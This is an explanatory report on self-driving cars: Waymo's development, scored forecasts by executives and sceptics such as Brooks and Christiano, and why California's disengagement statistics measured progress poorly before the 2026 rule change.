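Google's choice was not necessarily right for every company. The 2015 account consists of anecdotes about early technology and does not give a figure for how often people looked away. A carmaker could also use a camera to make drivers watch the road, as General Motors did with Super Cruise. Urmson, in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, acknowledged that driver assistance needed a smaller technical step. Driver assistance could also go on sale years earlier, while Google had nothing to sell until its software could drive without a person's help.

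### How deep learning changed perception

Around 2013 the project shifted its focus from freeways to city streets, where pedestrians, cyclists and parked lorries made driving much harder. In 2014, when the cars had driven nearly 700,000 miles, Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* reported that the software could detect hundreds of objects at once, including a stop sign in a crossing guard's hand and a cyclist's signals. Four months later Urmson acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that the car could not spot a police officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop, because it detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs. He also said that the team had not yet driven in snow and that it avoided heavy rain for safety reasons.

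Deep neural networks made rapid progress in image recognition around 2012, and Google's car engineers worked with the company's AI researchers to use them to detect pedestrians. A deep neural network is a program with many layers of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs with the pedestrians marked, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The error rate in detecting pedestrians fell about 100-fold within months, according to Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018).

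That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, which neither Dolgov's account nor the 2018 one gives. A published test showed a smaller gain. *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection With Deep Network Cascades* (Angelova, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector built at Google that missed an average of 26.2 percent of pedestrians in a standard set of dashboard-camera images, compared with 29.2 percent for the best competing method in the comparison. Google's detector used extra training data. The danger to real pedestrians is lower than these rates suggest, because a car gets many images of each person and also has lidar and radar.

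The bigger advance in this work was speed. A full-sized network was far too slow to check the 100,000 or so places in each image where a pedestrian might be. Angelova and colleagues therefore put cheaper filters in front of it:

1. A fast conventional filter discarded most of the image in about 7 milliseconds and left around 1,400 patches.
2. A tiny neural network checked those patches in another 7 milliseconds and passed on only the likely ones.
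3. A larger network examined what was left, which took about 53 milliseconds.

The total was 67 milliseconds per image, or 15 images a second, which was fast enough for a moving car.

Planning changed less. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) described the company's planner as a mixture of machine learning and "explicit reasoning" that continuously compared many possible actions. Engineers had refined it over 10 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation. Waymo had said earlier that year that it used deep networks in planning too, but they had not replaced the rest of the planner.

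Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 60 days of human driving and let it drive a minivan on a private test track. They judged it "not yet fully competitive" with conventional planning. The network relied on a separate perception system and a map rather than raw sensor data. Planning is harder to learn from examples than perception, partly because a bad decision can put the car in a position that careful human drivers rarely get into, so the training data contains few examples of what to do next.

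### Taking the human out

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, a blind man who had run the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, rode through Austin, Texas, from a park to a doctor's office with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo (2017) called it the world's first fully self-driving trip on public roads. The car, a small prototype named Firefly, had a top speed of 25 mph. The trip showed that Google was confident enough to do without a safety driver for one ride on a route it had prepared.

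For the next two years, the cars again drove with safety drivers at the wheel. By October 2016 they had covered 2 million miles, 90 percent of them on city streets, according to Fortune (2016). This was only about seven times the distance an average vehicle covers between police-reported crashes, and the safety drivers may have prevented some crashes.

Waymo began regular driverless operation in mid-October 2017, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. It ran Chrysler Pacifica minivans with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, where it had been testing with safety drivers since 2016. The cars stayed inside a fixed area, which The Hustle's *Waymo wins the self-driving car race… kinda* put at 100 square miles. An employee still rode along, generally in the back seat, and Waymo was not yet carrying the public.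 This was a bigger step than Mahan's trip because the cars now drove routinely without a safety driver.

In a separate programme, Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public in April 2017. In December 2018 it launched a commercial ride service, Waymo One (Waymo, 2018), with safety drivers still at the wheel. A few months before the launch, the cars were reportedly having trouble with turns and with merging into heavy traffic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona* (2020). At the end of 2018, Waymo had cars running without safety drivers, but it did not yet use them in its paid public service.

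In the summer of 2019 Waymo began privately carrying a few hundred chosen customers without safety drivers, as Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported. The customers had agreed not to discuss the rides publicly, so outsiders learned little about how well the cars drove. A few driverless trips may have happened earlier, since the company wrote in May 2018 that members of the public were starting to experience "fully self-driving rides". In 2020, before the public launch, only 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's rides were driverless, according to Waymo (2020).

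On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened the driverless service to its existing Waymo One customers, and over the following weeks to anyone who downloaded the app and got through the waiting list. Riders could bring friends and talk about their rides. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) stated that no one was driving the cars remotely, which did not rule out remote assistance.

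The driverless service covered 50 square miles, half the area that The Hustle had reported for the 2017 tests. Waymo planned to bring back some safety drivers later in the year, after fitting a barrier between the front and back seats as a pandemic precaution. The cars with safety drivers would serve about 100 square miles, according to Carscoops, twice the driverless area.

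## Predictions of imminent self-driving, 2012 to 2026

Waymo opened a small public driverless taxi service near Phoenix in October 2020. Under earlier forecasts, General Motors would have started running driverless taxis in big cities about a year before that, and more than a million Teslas would have been working as robotaxis by then.

Such forecasts often combine three claims that need separate scoring: that a car will drive itself with nobody watching the road, that a company will launch a limited service such as taxis in one city, and that most people will have access to driverless cars. These can come true many years apart. Google gave a blind man a ride with nobody in the driver's seat in 2015, and Waymo opened to the public five years later. By September 2026 Waymo served 15 major US cities (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026), but most Americans still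 couldn't hail a driverless car.

### Promises and outcomes

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, has tracked forecasts about self-driving cars since 2018. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 forecasts that major executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen had come due, and he judged that none of those had come true, even late. The table gives scores for a different set of forecasts, taken mostly from speeches, press releases, interviews and calls with investors.

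| Who and when | Claim | Kind | Due | What had happened by then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Launch | 2017 | Selected members of the public were riding in Waymo's cars, with safety drivers | Partly met |
| Nissan, August 2013 | It would be ready to sell several self-driving models | Launch | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance | Missed |
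| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Technology | 2017 | Tesla's drivers still had to supervise | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals would carry paying passengers | Launch | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI was starting rides in Miami, with safety drivers | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | Access | 2021 | Human drivers provided nearly all of them | Missed |
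| John Zimmer, same essay | Private car ownership would all but end in major US cities | Access | 2025 | It had not | Missed |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | Technology | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | Launch | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise was still testing with safety drivers | Missed |
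| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric cars in the first two years of production | Launch | About 2022 | Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars as late as May 2025 | Missed |
| Waymo and Fiat Chrysler, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 more minivans | Launch | No end date | Waymo's whole fleet was about 4,000 in October 2026 | Can't be scored |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | Access | 2020 | None | Missed |
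| Elon Musk, July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 would be complete | Technology | End of 2020 | Selected customers were trying test software under their own supervision | Missed |
| Elon Musk, July 2025 | Tesla's driverless rides would probably reach half the US population, if regulators agreed | Access | End of 2025 | Tesla ran a small service in Austin, with an employee in the front seat | Missed |
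| Elon Musk, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | Launch | End of 2025 | In November he cut the target to about 60 | Missed |
| Waymo, by January 2026 | Service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | Launch | End of 2026 | Waymo was operating in all five by February | Met |

The figures for Waymo's Jaguars and for Tesla's Austin fleet come from Brooks.

Brin gets partial credit because he spoke of people experiencing the cars, and by 2017 some people in Arizona could. He had not promised an empty driver's seat. Musk's 2020 claim is harder to score because "basic" could mean that the software would attempt every manoeuvre, which Tesla's test version roughly did that autumn. But it still needed a supervisor on every trip, which rules out Level 5.

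Waymo's 2018 orders set only a maximum number of cars, so it broke no formal promise by buying fewer. But the companies presented the orders as plans. Waymo said 20,000 Jaguars could provide a million trips a day, which is seven times the rate it was aiming for in 2026.

The only prediction that clearly came true was also the least ambitious. Waymo was already running driverless services in five cities when it promised five more, and it had kept a similar promise to open in Austin and Atlanta during 2025. It was predicting that it would repeat something it had done several times, while Tesla was predicting a large expansion of a service that still needed an employee in every car. Waymo's short horizon does not explain the difference, since Musk's forecasts of July and October 2025 also had only months to run.

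### Why the optimists expected it soon

The optimists had evidence for their predictions. Many people regarded perception as the main obstacle, and neural networks improved it so quickly after 2012 that driving seemed close to solved, but planning improved more slowly.

The falling rate of failures in road tests was another reason for optimism. Suppose a test car needs help every 1,000 miles, and its makers want it to go 300,000 miles, about as far as an average vehicle goes between police-reported crashes. If the distance between failures grows by a factor r each year, the wait is

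years = ln(300) / ln(r)

If the car improves fourfold each year, it is ready to launch in 4.1 years. If it only doubles each year, it takes 8.2 years, and if it improves by 50 percent a year, it takes 14. Someone who extrapolated from two good years could honestly promise a launch in four or five years and be wrong by a decade if progress slowed.

There was good reason to expect improvement to slow as the cars became more reliable. A million test miles gives engineers about 1,000 failures to study if the car fails every 1,000 miles, but only ten if it fails every 100,000. The remaining failures are also likely to have less in common, so fixing one does less to prevent the others.

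Tesla's customers drove far more miles than any test fleet, and Musk argued in 2019 that their cars would make up for this shortage of examples by supplying the rare situations the software needed to learn from. This was a sensible argument about training data, but it gave no reason to expect self-driving cars in 2020 rather than 2030, because nobody knew how many examples would be enough.

Executives also had reasons to name an early date. Tesla had been selling its "Full Self-Driving" package since 2016, years before the software existed in the form customers expected. Brooks calls the prospect of owners' cars earning money as taxis "the carrot" that got many buyers to pay for it. General Motors gave its 2019 date to investors. A company could attract money, staff and customers with an early forecast even if it proved wrong, and might lose them to a competitor if it was more cautious.

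High valuations do not prove that investors believed the predicted dates, because an investor who thought a forecast was probably false could still buy the shares. If a successful robotaxi company would be worth $500 billion, a 10 percent chance of success justifies a price of $50 billion.

### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher with no cars to sell, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he talked to disagreed. He lost, and in *Self driving car bets* (2023) he considered Phoenix in 2022 the first deployment that might have met the terms.

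He had put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, at 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017, and below 50 percent by 2018. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he reasoned in fairly general terms that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident that today's limitations will last.

With hindsight, Christiano thinks he should have said 30 to 40 percent. He also thinks 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60, because the date depended on chance events such as the pandemic. The arithmetic gives him some support, because someone who said 10 percent gave the actual outcome a 90 percent probability and Christiano gave it 40 percent, so the result favours the sceptic by only 2.25 to 1. The dozen bets add little evidence, because they all depended on roughly the same event.

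The terms of the bet were also unclear. A reader of his post pointed out that Cruise operated in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix, and had expanded to or announced plans for several other cities. Others replied that waiting lists and night-only hours made it doubtful that most of these cities counted. Even a generous count fell short of ten, but a bet on the number of cities where a service is "available" needs to specify who can get a ride and when.

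Christiano disputes the common view that the whole field was wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he talked to in 2016 thought 50 percent was too high, and the three people he met who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. The sample is small, and someone looking for people to bet against will meet a lot of sceptics. Still, his account suggests that the executives in the table were not reporting a consensus among engineers.

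Christiano's main lesson is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside. One commenter explained that engineers solve what everyone considers the main obstacle, then find many smaller problems that each have to be solved before anyone can use the product. Christiano also decided to give slightly more weight to sceptical experts. He doubts that reliability will hold back other uses of AI as much, since a software engineer can test code before relying on it, while a driver has to react at once.

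In the comments, Christiano gave a new median forecast of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for when the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that Waymo reached its tenth market in February 2026. One of the ten, Orlando, is not among the 50 largest cities, so on a strict reading the date was a little later. Christiano's original bet was therefore about two and a half years too early. His new forecast was very good, though he said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements.

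### How the sceptics did

Brooks published his dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explained that he was reacting to hype, which had led people to expect, among other things, that truck drivers' jobs would soon disappear.

| Forecast of January 2018 | Brooks's date | What has happened | Score |
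|---|---|---|---|
| A lane of a public freeway reserved for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | None exists | Right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 | Right only if suburbs don't count |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo reached its tenth market in February 2026 | Right |
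| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo operates in 15 cities | Very probably right |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Wrong by about eight years |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | No city is known to be planning it | Open, but in trouble |

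This is a better record than the executives', partly because of how Brooks worded his forecasts. A forecast of "not before 2021" is wrong only if the event happens earlier. His forecast for the freeway lane therefore counts as correct, even though the lane hasn't been built and may never be. The ban on human drivers is his only self-driving forecast with a latest date, and Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, concedes that it is "in grave danger".

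Brooks's 2032 forecast is his clearest error. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he described, but not that it is driverless, because people elsewhere can advise the cars. He created a scoring category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this. After two dozen rides in 2025, he also complains that the car sets the pick-up point and rarely stops right at his house.

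The second complaint is partly justified, since the forecast specified arbitrary locations, but the first is weaker. Brooks writes that remote help is not what Level 4 promises, but SAE International's definitions allow it. He also reports a belief that the cars need help every few miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives state data for the third quarter of 2026, when Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles. The count may leave out questions that a remote worker answered before the car had to stop.

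In mid-2026 Brooks himself changed the definition, allowing services with remote assistance to count towards his 50-city forecast because "the world has changed out from under me". This was generous, since it made that forecast easier to prove wrong. But the same definition should apply to his 2032 forecast, which plainly failed by that standard. General Motors had promised driverless taxis at scale in dense cities by 2019. If Waymo's San Francisco service of 2024 counts as the first, GM's date was about five years too early and Brooks's eight years too late.

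Other sceptics concluded too soon that they had been proved right. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits the previous October, but Waymo kept operating, and little more than two years later it was giving half a million paid rides a week.

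The writer Tim Lee argued more carefully in a bet with Ryan Avent, which National Review reported. Lee doubted that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s, partly because of liability and regulation. The bet was about whether the cars would be widely available to people without driving licences. Waymo's passengers don't need a licence, so the outcome depends largely on whether a taxi service in 15 cities counts as "widely available".

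### Forecasts still open in December 2026

Waymo's most prominent target, one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, falls due this month. In February its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described how the company could reach it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo was then providing about 400,000 a week in six cities. In March it announced 500,000. To double that by December, it had to grow by 8 percent a month. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, estimates that it grew by about 5 percent a month between April 2025 and February 2026.

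A Waymo spokesperson gave the company's latest count, "over half a million trips each week", on 17 November. Alphabet, Waymo's parent, gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls. FutureSearch thinks the number is between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. But miles are a poor guide to rides. Hubbard found that Waymo's California mileage rose 18 percent in the third quarter while its rides there fell 3 percent, and that 47.9 percent of the miles had no passenger aboard.

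California's figure was about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record for the state. To reach a million, Waymo would have needed another 643,000 from the rest of the country, which is more than the national total it last confirmed. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo also restricted freeway trips in its other markets, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Even from 700,000 rides a week in mid-November, the company would have to grow by 43 percent in six weeks, so it will almost certainly miss the target.

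The fleet plan is less official. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in October that Waymo wanted to expand from 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) adds that the company had just borrowed $5 billion to expand. Recall filings in November covered 4,488 cars, only 16 percent more than in June, so Waymo also looks unable to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. To reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, its fleet would have to grow by nearly 12 percent a month, compared with about 3 percent a month since June.

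Waymo may have more trouble finding passengers than money or vehicles. The loan alone comes to more than $300,000 for each additional car, and Hyundai says it plans to build tens of thousands of robotaxis for the company. But the empty miles in California could mean that the fleet is already growing faster than demand. Hubbard lists that as one possible explanation, along with preparation for new areas and the after-effects of an earlier pause in freeway driving.

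Some open forecasts will be hard to judge because they are vaguely worded. In February Waymo (2026) said it was "laying the groundwork" for rides in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London. Many readers would take this as a promise to open in all of them that year, but it could mean only testing, which is what Waymo was doing in Tokyo and London in October.

Brooks has marked his 50-city forecast as correct, 18 months early. He argued that Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027. It had 15 by the autumn, so it now needs to slightly more than triple, but he is still very likely to be right. In March Waymo listed 21 future cities, some abroad, and opening in all of them would have brought its total to only 31.

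In his 2023 comment, Christiano also gave a median date of about January 2027 for a stricter milestone. It requires ten large cities where a self-driving service could handle more than half of all commutes, taking into account bad weather and addresses outside the service area.

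## Disengagement reports and what they measured, 2014 to 2026

Most developers published almost nothing about how well their cars drove, so people had little evidence against which to check the companies' forecasts. The main exception was the number of disengagements, which California collected. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving ends and the safety driver takes control. Every year, journalists divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the results.

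### What California required

A 2014 California rule required each company with a testing permit to file an annual report of its miles and disengagements on the state's public roads. After a longer first period, each reporting year ran from December to November.

A takeover counted as a disengagement if the system detected a failure in its own technology, or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. Companies had to report where each disengagement happened and what caused it.

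Much of the driving was exempt from reporting. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports left out simulation, private roads, tests in other states and systems below Level 3. They also left out service under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. Tesla therefore did not have to report takeovers for its Level 2 "Full Self-Driving" software, and Waymo did not have to report them for its paid driverless rides. Waymo's report for 2025 covers 3.3 million miles, a tenth of the distance its cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026.

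In 2024 the California Legislature passed *Assembly Bill No. 3061*, which would have extended disengagement reports to deployed cars, but the governor vetoed it that September.

### Three companies' results

The table gives the average number of miles per disengagement. A dash means no figure.

| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | About 55 | – |
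| 2017 | 5,595 | About 1,250 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 118 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 145 |
| 2021 | – | 42,202 | – |
| 2022 | – | About 96,000 | – |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements reported | 142 |
| 2024 | Below 19,234 | – | – |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | – |

Waymo's figures up to 2018 come from its own accounts (Waymo, 2016; Waymo, 2019), and Cruise's first two come from Claims Journal (2018). *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists the results for 2019 and 2020. Later figures come mainly from techyes, The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

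Waymo's figure in the table grew 24-fold in the five years to 2020, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 720,000 miles in 2025. Waymo instead reported 19,234 miles, a third less than in 2020, although by then it had expanded from one driverless service near Phoenix to services in five cities.

Cruise reported no disengagements in 2023 over 583,624 miles with safety drivers. That October, California suspended the company's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, by contrast, reported worsening disengagement figures while its service succeeded.

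### Why the number misleads

Companies had a lot of freedom over what to report. Waymo's cars left automated mode many thousands of times in 2016, according to its report for that year, but the company listed only 124 disengagements. It considered most of the others routine, such as a driver taking over to make the ride smoother. The rule allowed this because it covered only takeovers that safety "requires".

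Waymo also replayed drivers' takeovers in a simulator to predict what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in. A company could use the same method to report fewer takeovers, by leaving out those in which the simulation shows that the car would have driven safely. The Robot Report noted that some companies might report such takeovers and others might not.

Some of the changes are too large to be plausible improvements in driving. Apple's figure rose about 100-fold in one year. Mercedes reported 1,167 disengagements in 2020 and none in 2023. Changes in what these companies counted or tested probably explain much of this.

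Even a company that counts consistently can report progress that has little to do with how its car handles traffic. Waymo's overall rate fell by 75 percent in 2016, but its two kinds of disengagement fell by very different amounts:

| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system detected a failure | 0.64 | 0.07 | −89% |
| The driver took over for safety | 0.16 | 0.13 | −19% |
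| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | −75% |

The system ran thousands of self-checks every second and handed control to the driver if it found a fault, such as a broken wire or an odd reading from a motion sensor. Fewer such alarms made the car more useful, and perhaps safer. But drivers still took over for safety reasons almost as often as before, so the fourfold improvement in the headline figure greatly overstates how much better the car drove.

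Disengagement figures depended partly on where a company drove, and companies that looked for difficult roads got worse numbers. In 2016 Waymo did most of its California driving in and around Mountain View, a suburban city. Sherwood News pointed out that a company could drive easy miles in California and do its difficult testing elsewhere. Waymo wrote in 2019 that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing" because they revealed problems to fix. Waymo had an interest in saying this, but it was right. Driving in new territory may partly explain why Waymo drove fewer miles per disengagement in 2023 and 2025 than in 2020, though the totals can't confirm that.

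A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that a company's disengagement rate may fall as its drivers come to trust the car, even if the software hasn't changed. A safety driver who stopped watching the road, as Google's employees did in their borrowed Lexus cars, would report very few disengagements but would also be less likely to prevent a crash.

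A company can change its disengagement rate by changing how readily its software hands over control, even if the car drives no better or worse. Companies also test several software versions at once. Waymo objected in 2021 that its figure mixed different vehicles, software and test objectives, and so could not be used to predict real-world performance. The objection is more credible because Waymo was then at the top of the ranking.

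The most serious problem is that the total treats an unnecessary takeover the same as one that prevents a death. Suppose two companies each drive a million test miles on the same streets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 200 | 80 |
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 5 | 20 |
| Takeovers the company reports | 200 | 25 |
| Reported miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Miles per prevented crash | 200,000 | 50,000 |

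Fleet A's drivers take over whenever they have any doubt, and the company reports every case. Fleet B's drivers wait longer, and the company leaves out 55 takeovers that its simulator classed as unnecessary. Fleet B reports a disengagement rate one-eighth of Fleet A's, but without safety drivers its cars would crash four times as often as Fleet A's.

People often compared miles per disengagement with human crash rates. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* says Waymo's 17,311 miles per disengagement in 2023 "isn't great" and compares it with a collision about every 200,000 miles for an average US driver. But not every disengagement prevents a collision. If one in 17 had prevented a police-reported crash, Waymo's test cars would have matched the average vehicle's rate of such crashes without human intervention. The published totals don't show the actual share.

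The rankings also depended on very few events. In 2020 Waymo ranked first with 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles, Cruise second with 27 in 770,049, and the Chinese company AutoX third with only two disengagements. If disengagements happen independently and at random, 21 events are consistent with a true average of 13 to 32 (a 95 percent interval). Waymo's true rate could therefore have been between about 19,600 and 48,400 miles per disengagement, and Cruise's between about 19,600 and 43,300, so there was no good reason to rank Waymo above Cruise.

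### What researchers found in the reports

Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, analysed about 39,000 disengagements over 14 million miles, mostly from 2019 to 2022. Safety drivers started 77 percent of them and the system started the rest. The study sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Operator takeover | 39% |
| Planning | 17% |
| Surroundings and other road users | 16% |
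| Control of the car | 16% |
| Perception | 10% |
| Hardware and software | 2% |

Planning problems were more common than perception problems, which fits the slower progress in planning after 2012. But the biggest category records only that a person took over, not why, so the real causes could be distributed quite differently.

The sample also includes few events from the leading companies. Waymo and Cruise together account for 3 percent of them, while Toyota, Apple and Mercedes account for 61 percent. The counts may be too high. Kohanpour and colleagues count 6,934 disengagements for 2020, but the companies' totals in Crowe's list add up to about 3,700. The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best.

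*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) avoids some of this by looking at companies separately. In its data from December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. These rates agree with what the companies reported, but they come from the same self-reported events, so they can't show whether the companies left any out.

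*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews several earlier studies that looked for patterns in the disengagement counts. Two from 2018 found, as expected, that a company's total disengagements rose with its total miles. Dixit and colleagues (2016) found that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones. The review treats this as a sign of how far test drivers trusted the cars, but a month with more driving would produce more of both. The DMV set no standard categories for causes, so each research team created its own, and their results are hard to compare.

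*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports another survey's finding that automatic disengagements became less common with experience while manual ones remained frequent. The paper attributes the difference to people's lack of trust in the technology. Waymo's 2016 figures show the same pattern. Another possible reason is that teaching a car to judge other drivers' intentions is much harder than fixing a loose connection or a faulty self-check, in which case the drivers were right to keep taking over.

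### What the number was good for

Outsiders used the reports because they had little other data. Claims Journal (2020) called them the American public's only standardised measure of the technology. Juliussen's *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (2024) still described them as the main public data for assessing the companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) also analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 as a first step towards defining the crash risks of automated vehicles.

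Very large differences between companies were informative, however. Waymo drove more than 95 percent of California's test miles in 2016 but had only 124 of the 2,578 disengagements in IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" but judged that only Waymo's and Cruise's numbers suggested real capability. Both companies later ran driverless services. Apple, which had a disengagement every 118 to 145 miles in 2019, 2020 and 2023, had no permit for driverless testing.

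One company's trend can also be informative if its routes, drivers and definitions stay much the same. Cruise's figure rose about 500-fold between 2016 and 2020, too large a rise to plausibly attribute to creative counting alone. The later, smaller changes are much harder to interpret. Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in 2025, when the company was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Consumer Watchdog presented the drop as evidence that Nuro wasn't ready to carry Uber's passengers. The drop was a reason to ask questions, but the totals can't be used to separate worse driving from harder tests or a new vehicle.

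A reader could use disengagement reports to distinguish a company whose cars needed help every 100 miles from one whose cars needed it every 10,000, but not to determine which of two leading companies was ahead or whether either could safely remove the driver.

### Tesla owners' logs

California's rule never covered takeovers by Tesla's customers, so some owners log their trips and takeovers on volunteer websites. The sites calculate the average distance between takeovers for each software version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has used Tesla data to study progress in self-driving.

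These logs cover ordinary roads in many places, and Tesla doesn't choose which takeovers they include. But the volunteers are not a random sample of drivers, and they choose which trips to record. Some may mostly use the software where it works well, which makes it look better, while others may seek out junctions where it is likely to fail, which makes it look worse. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain. Owners also have to judge whether a takeover prevented a crash or only embarrassment.

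The sample can also change over time. Suppose 100 owners each drive 1,000 miles a month with the software. Half live where it needs a takeover every 50 miles, and half where it needs one every 500. Together they log 1,100 takeovers in 100,000 miles, or one every 91 miles. Now suppose 40 of the owners in the difficult areas stop using it out of frustration. The remaining 60 log 300 takeovers in 60,000 miles, or one every 200 miles. The average distance between takeovers has more than doubled without any change to the software.

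A comparison is more convincing if the same owners drive the same commute with the old and new versions. Even then, the result is for a supervised car, so it is weak evidence of how the car would behave with nobody ready to take over.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that abolished disengagement reports. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, even a routine one. That description is hard to reconcile with the DMV's earlier statement, quoted in Waymo's 2016 report, that it had worded the definition so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". Companies interpreted that definition differently, which was a large part of the problem with the reports.

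The final text keeps the measures and thresholds that the DMV proposed in February:

| Report | What a company must report | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it | Testing and deployment |
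| Hard braking | Braking by the automated system that cuts speed by at least 3 metres a second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | The distance driven in automated mode | Testing and deployment |

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out which permits each report covers. Reports for test vehicles are monthly and become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest.

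The system-failure report closes one loophole in the old rule by requiring a company to report every such failure, whatever its simulations predict. Fleet B could no longer leave out a malfunction because its simulator found that the car would have been fine. But someone still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. If the equipment is working and the car misjudges a gap in traffic, one company might call that a failure to drive reliably and another might call the takeover a precaution.

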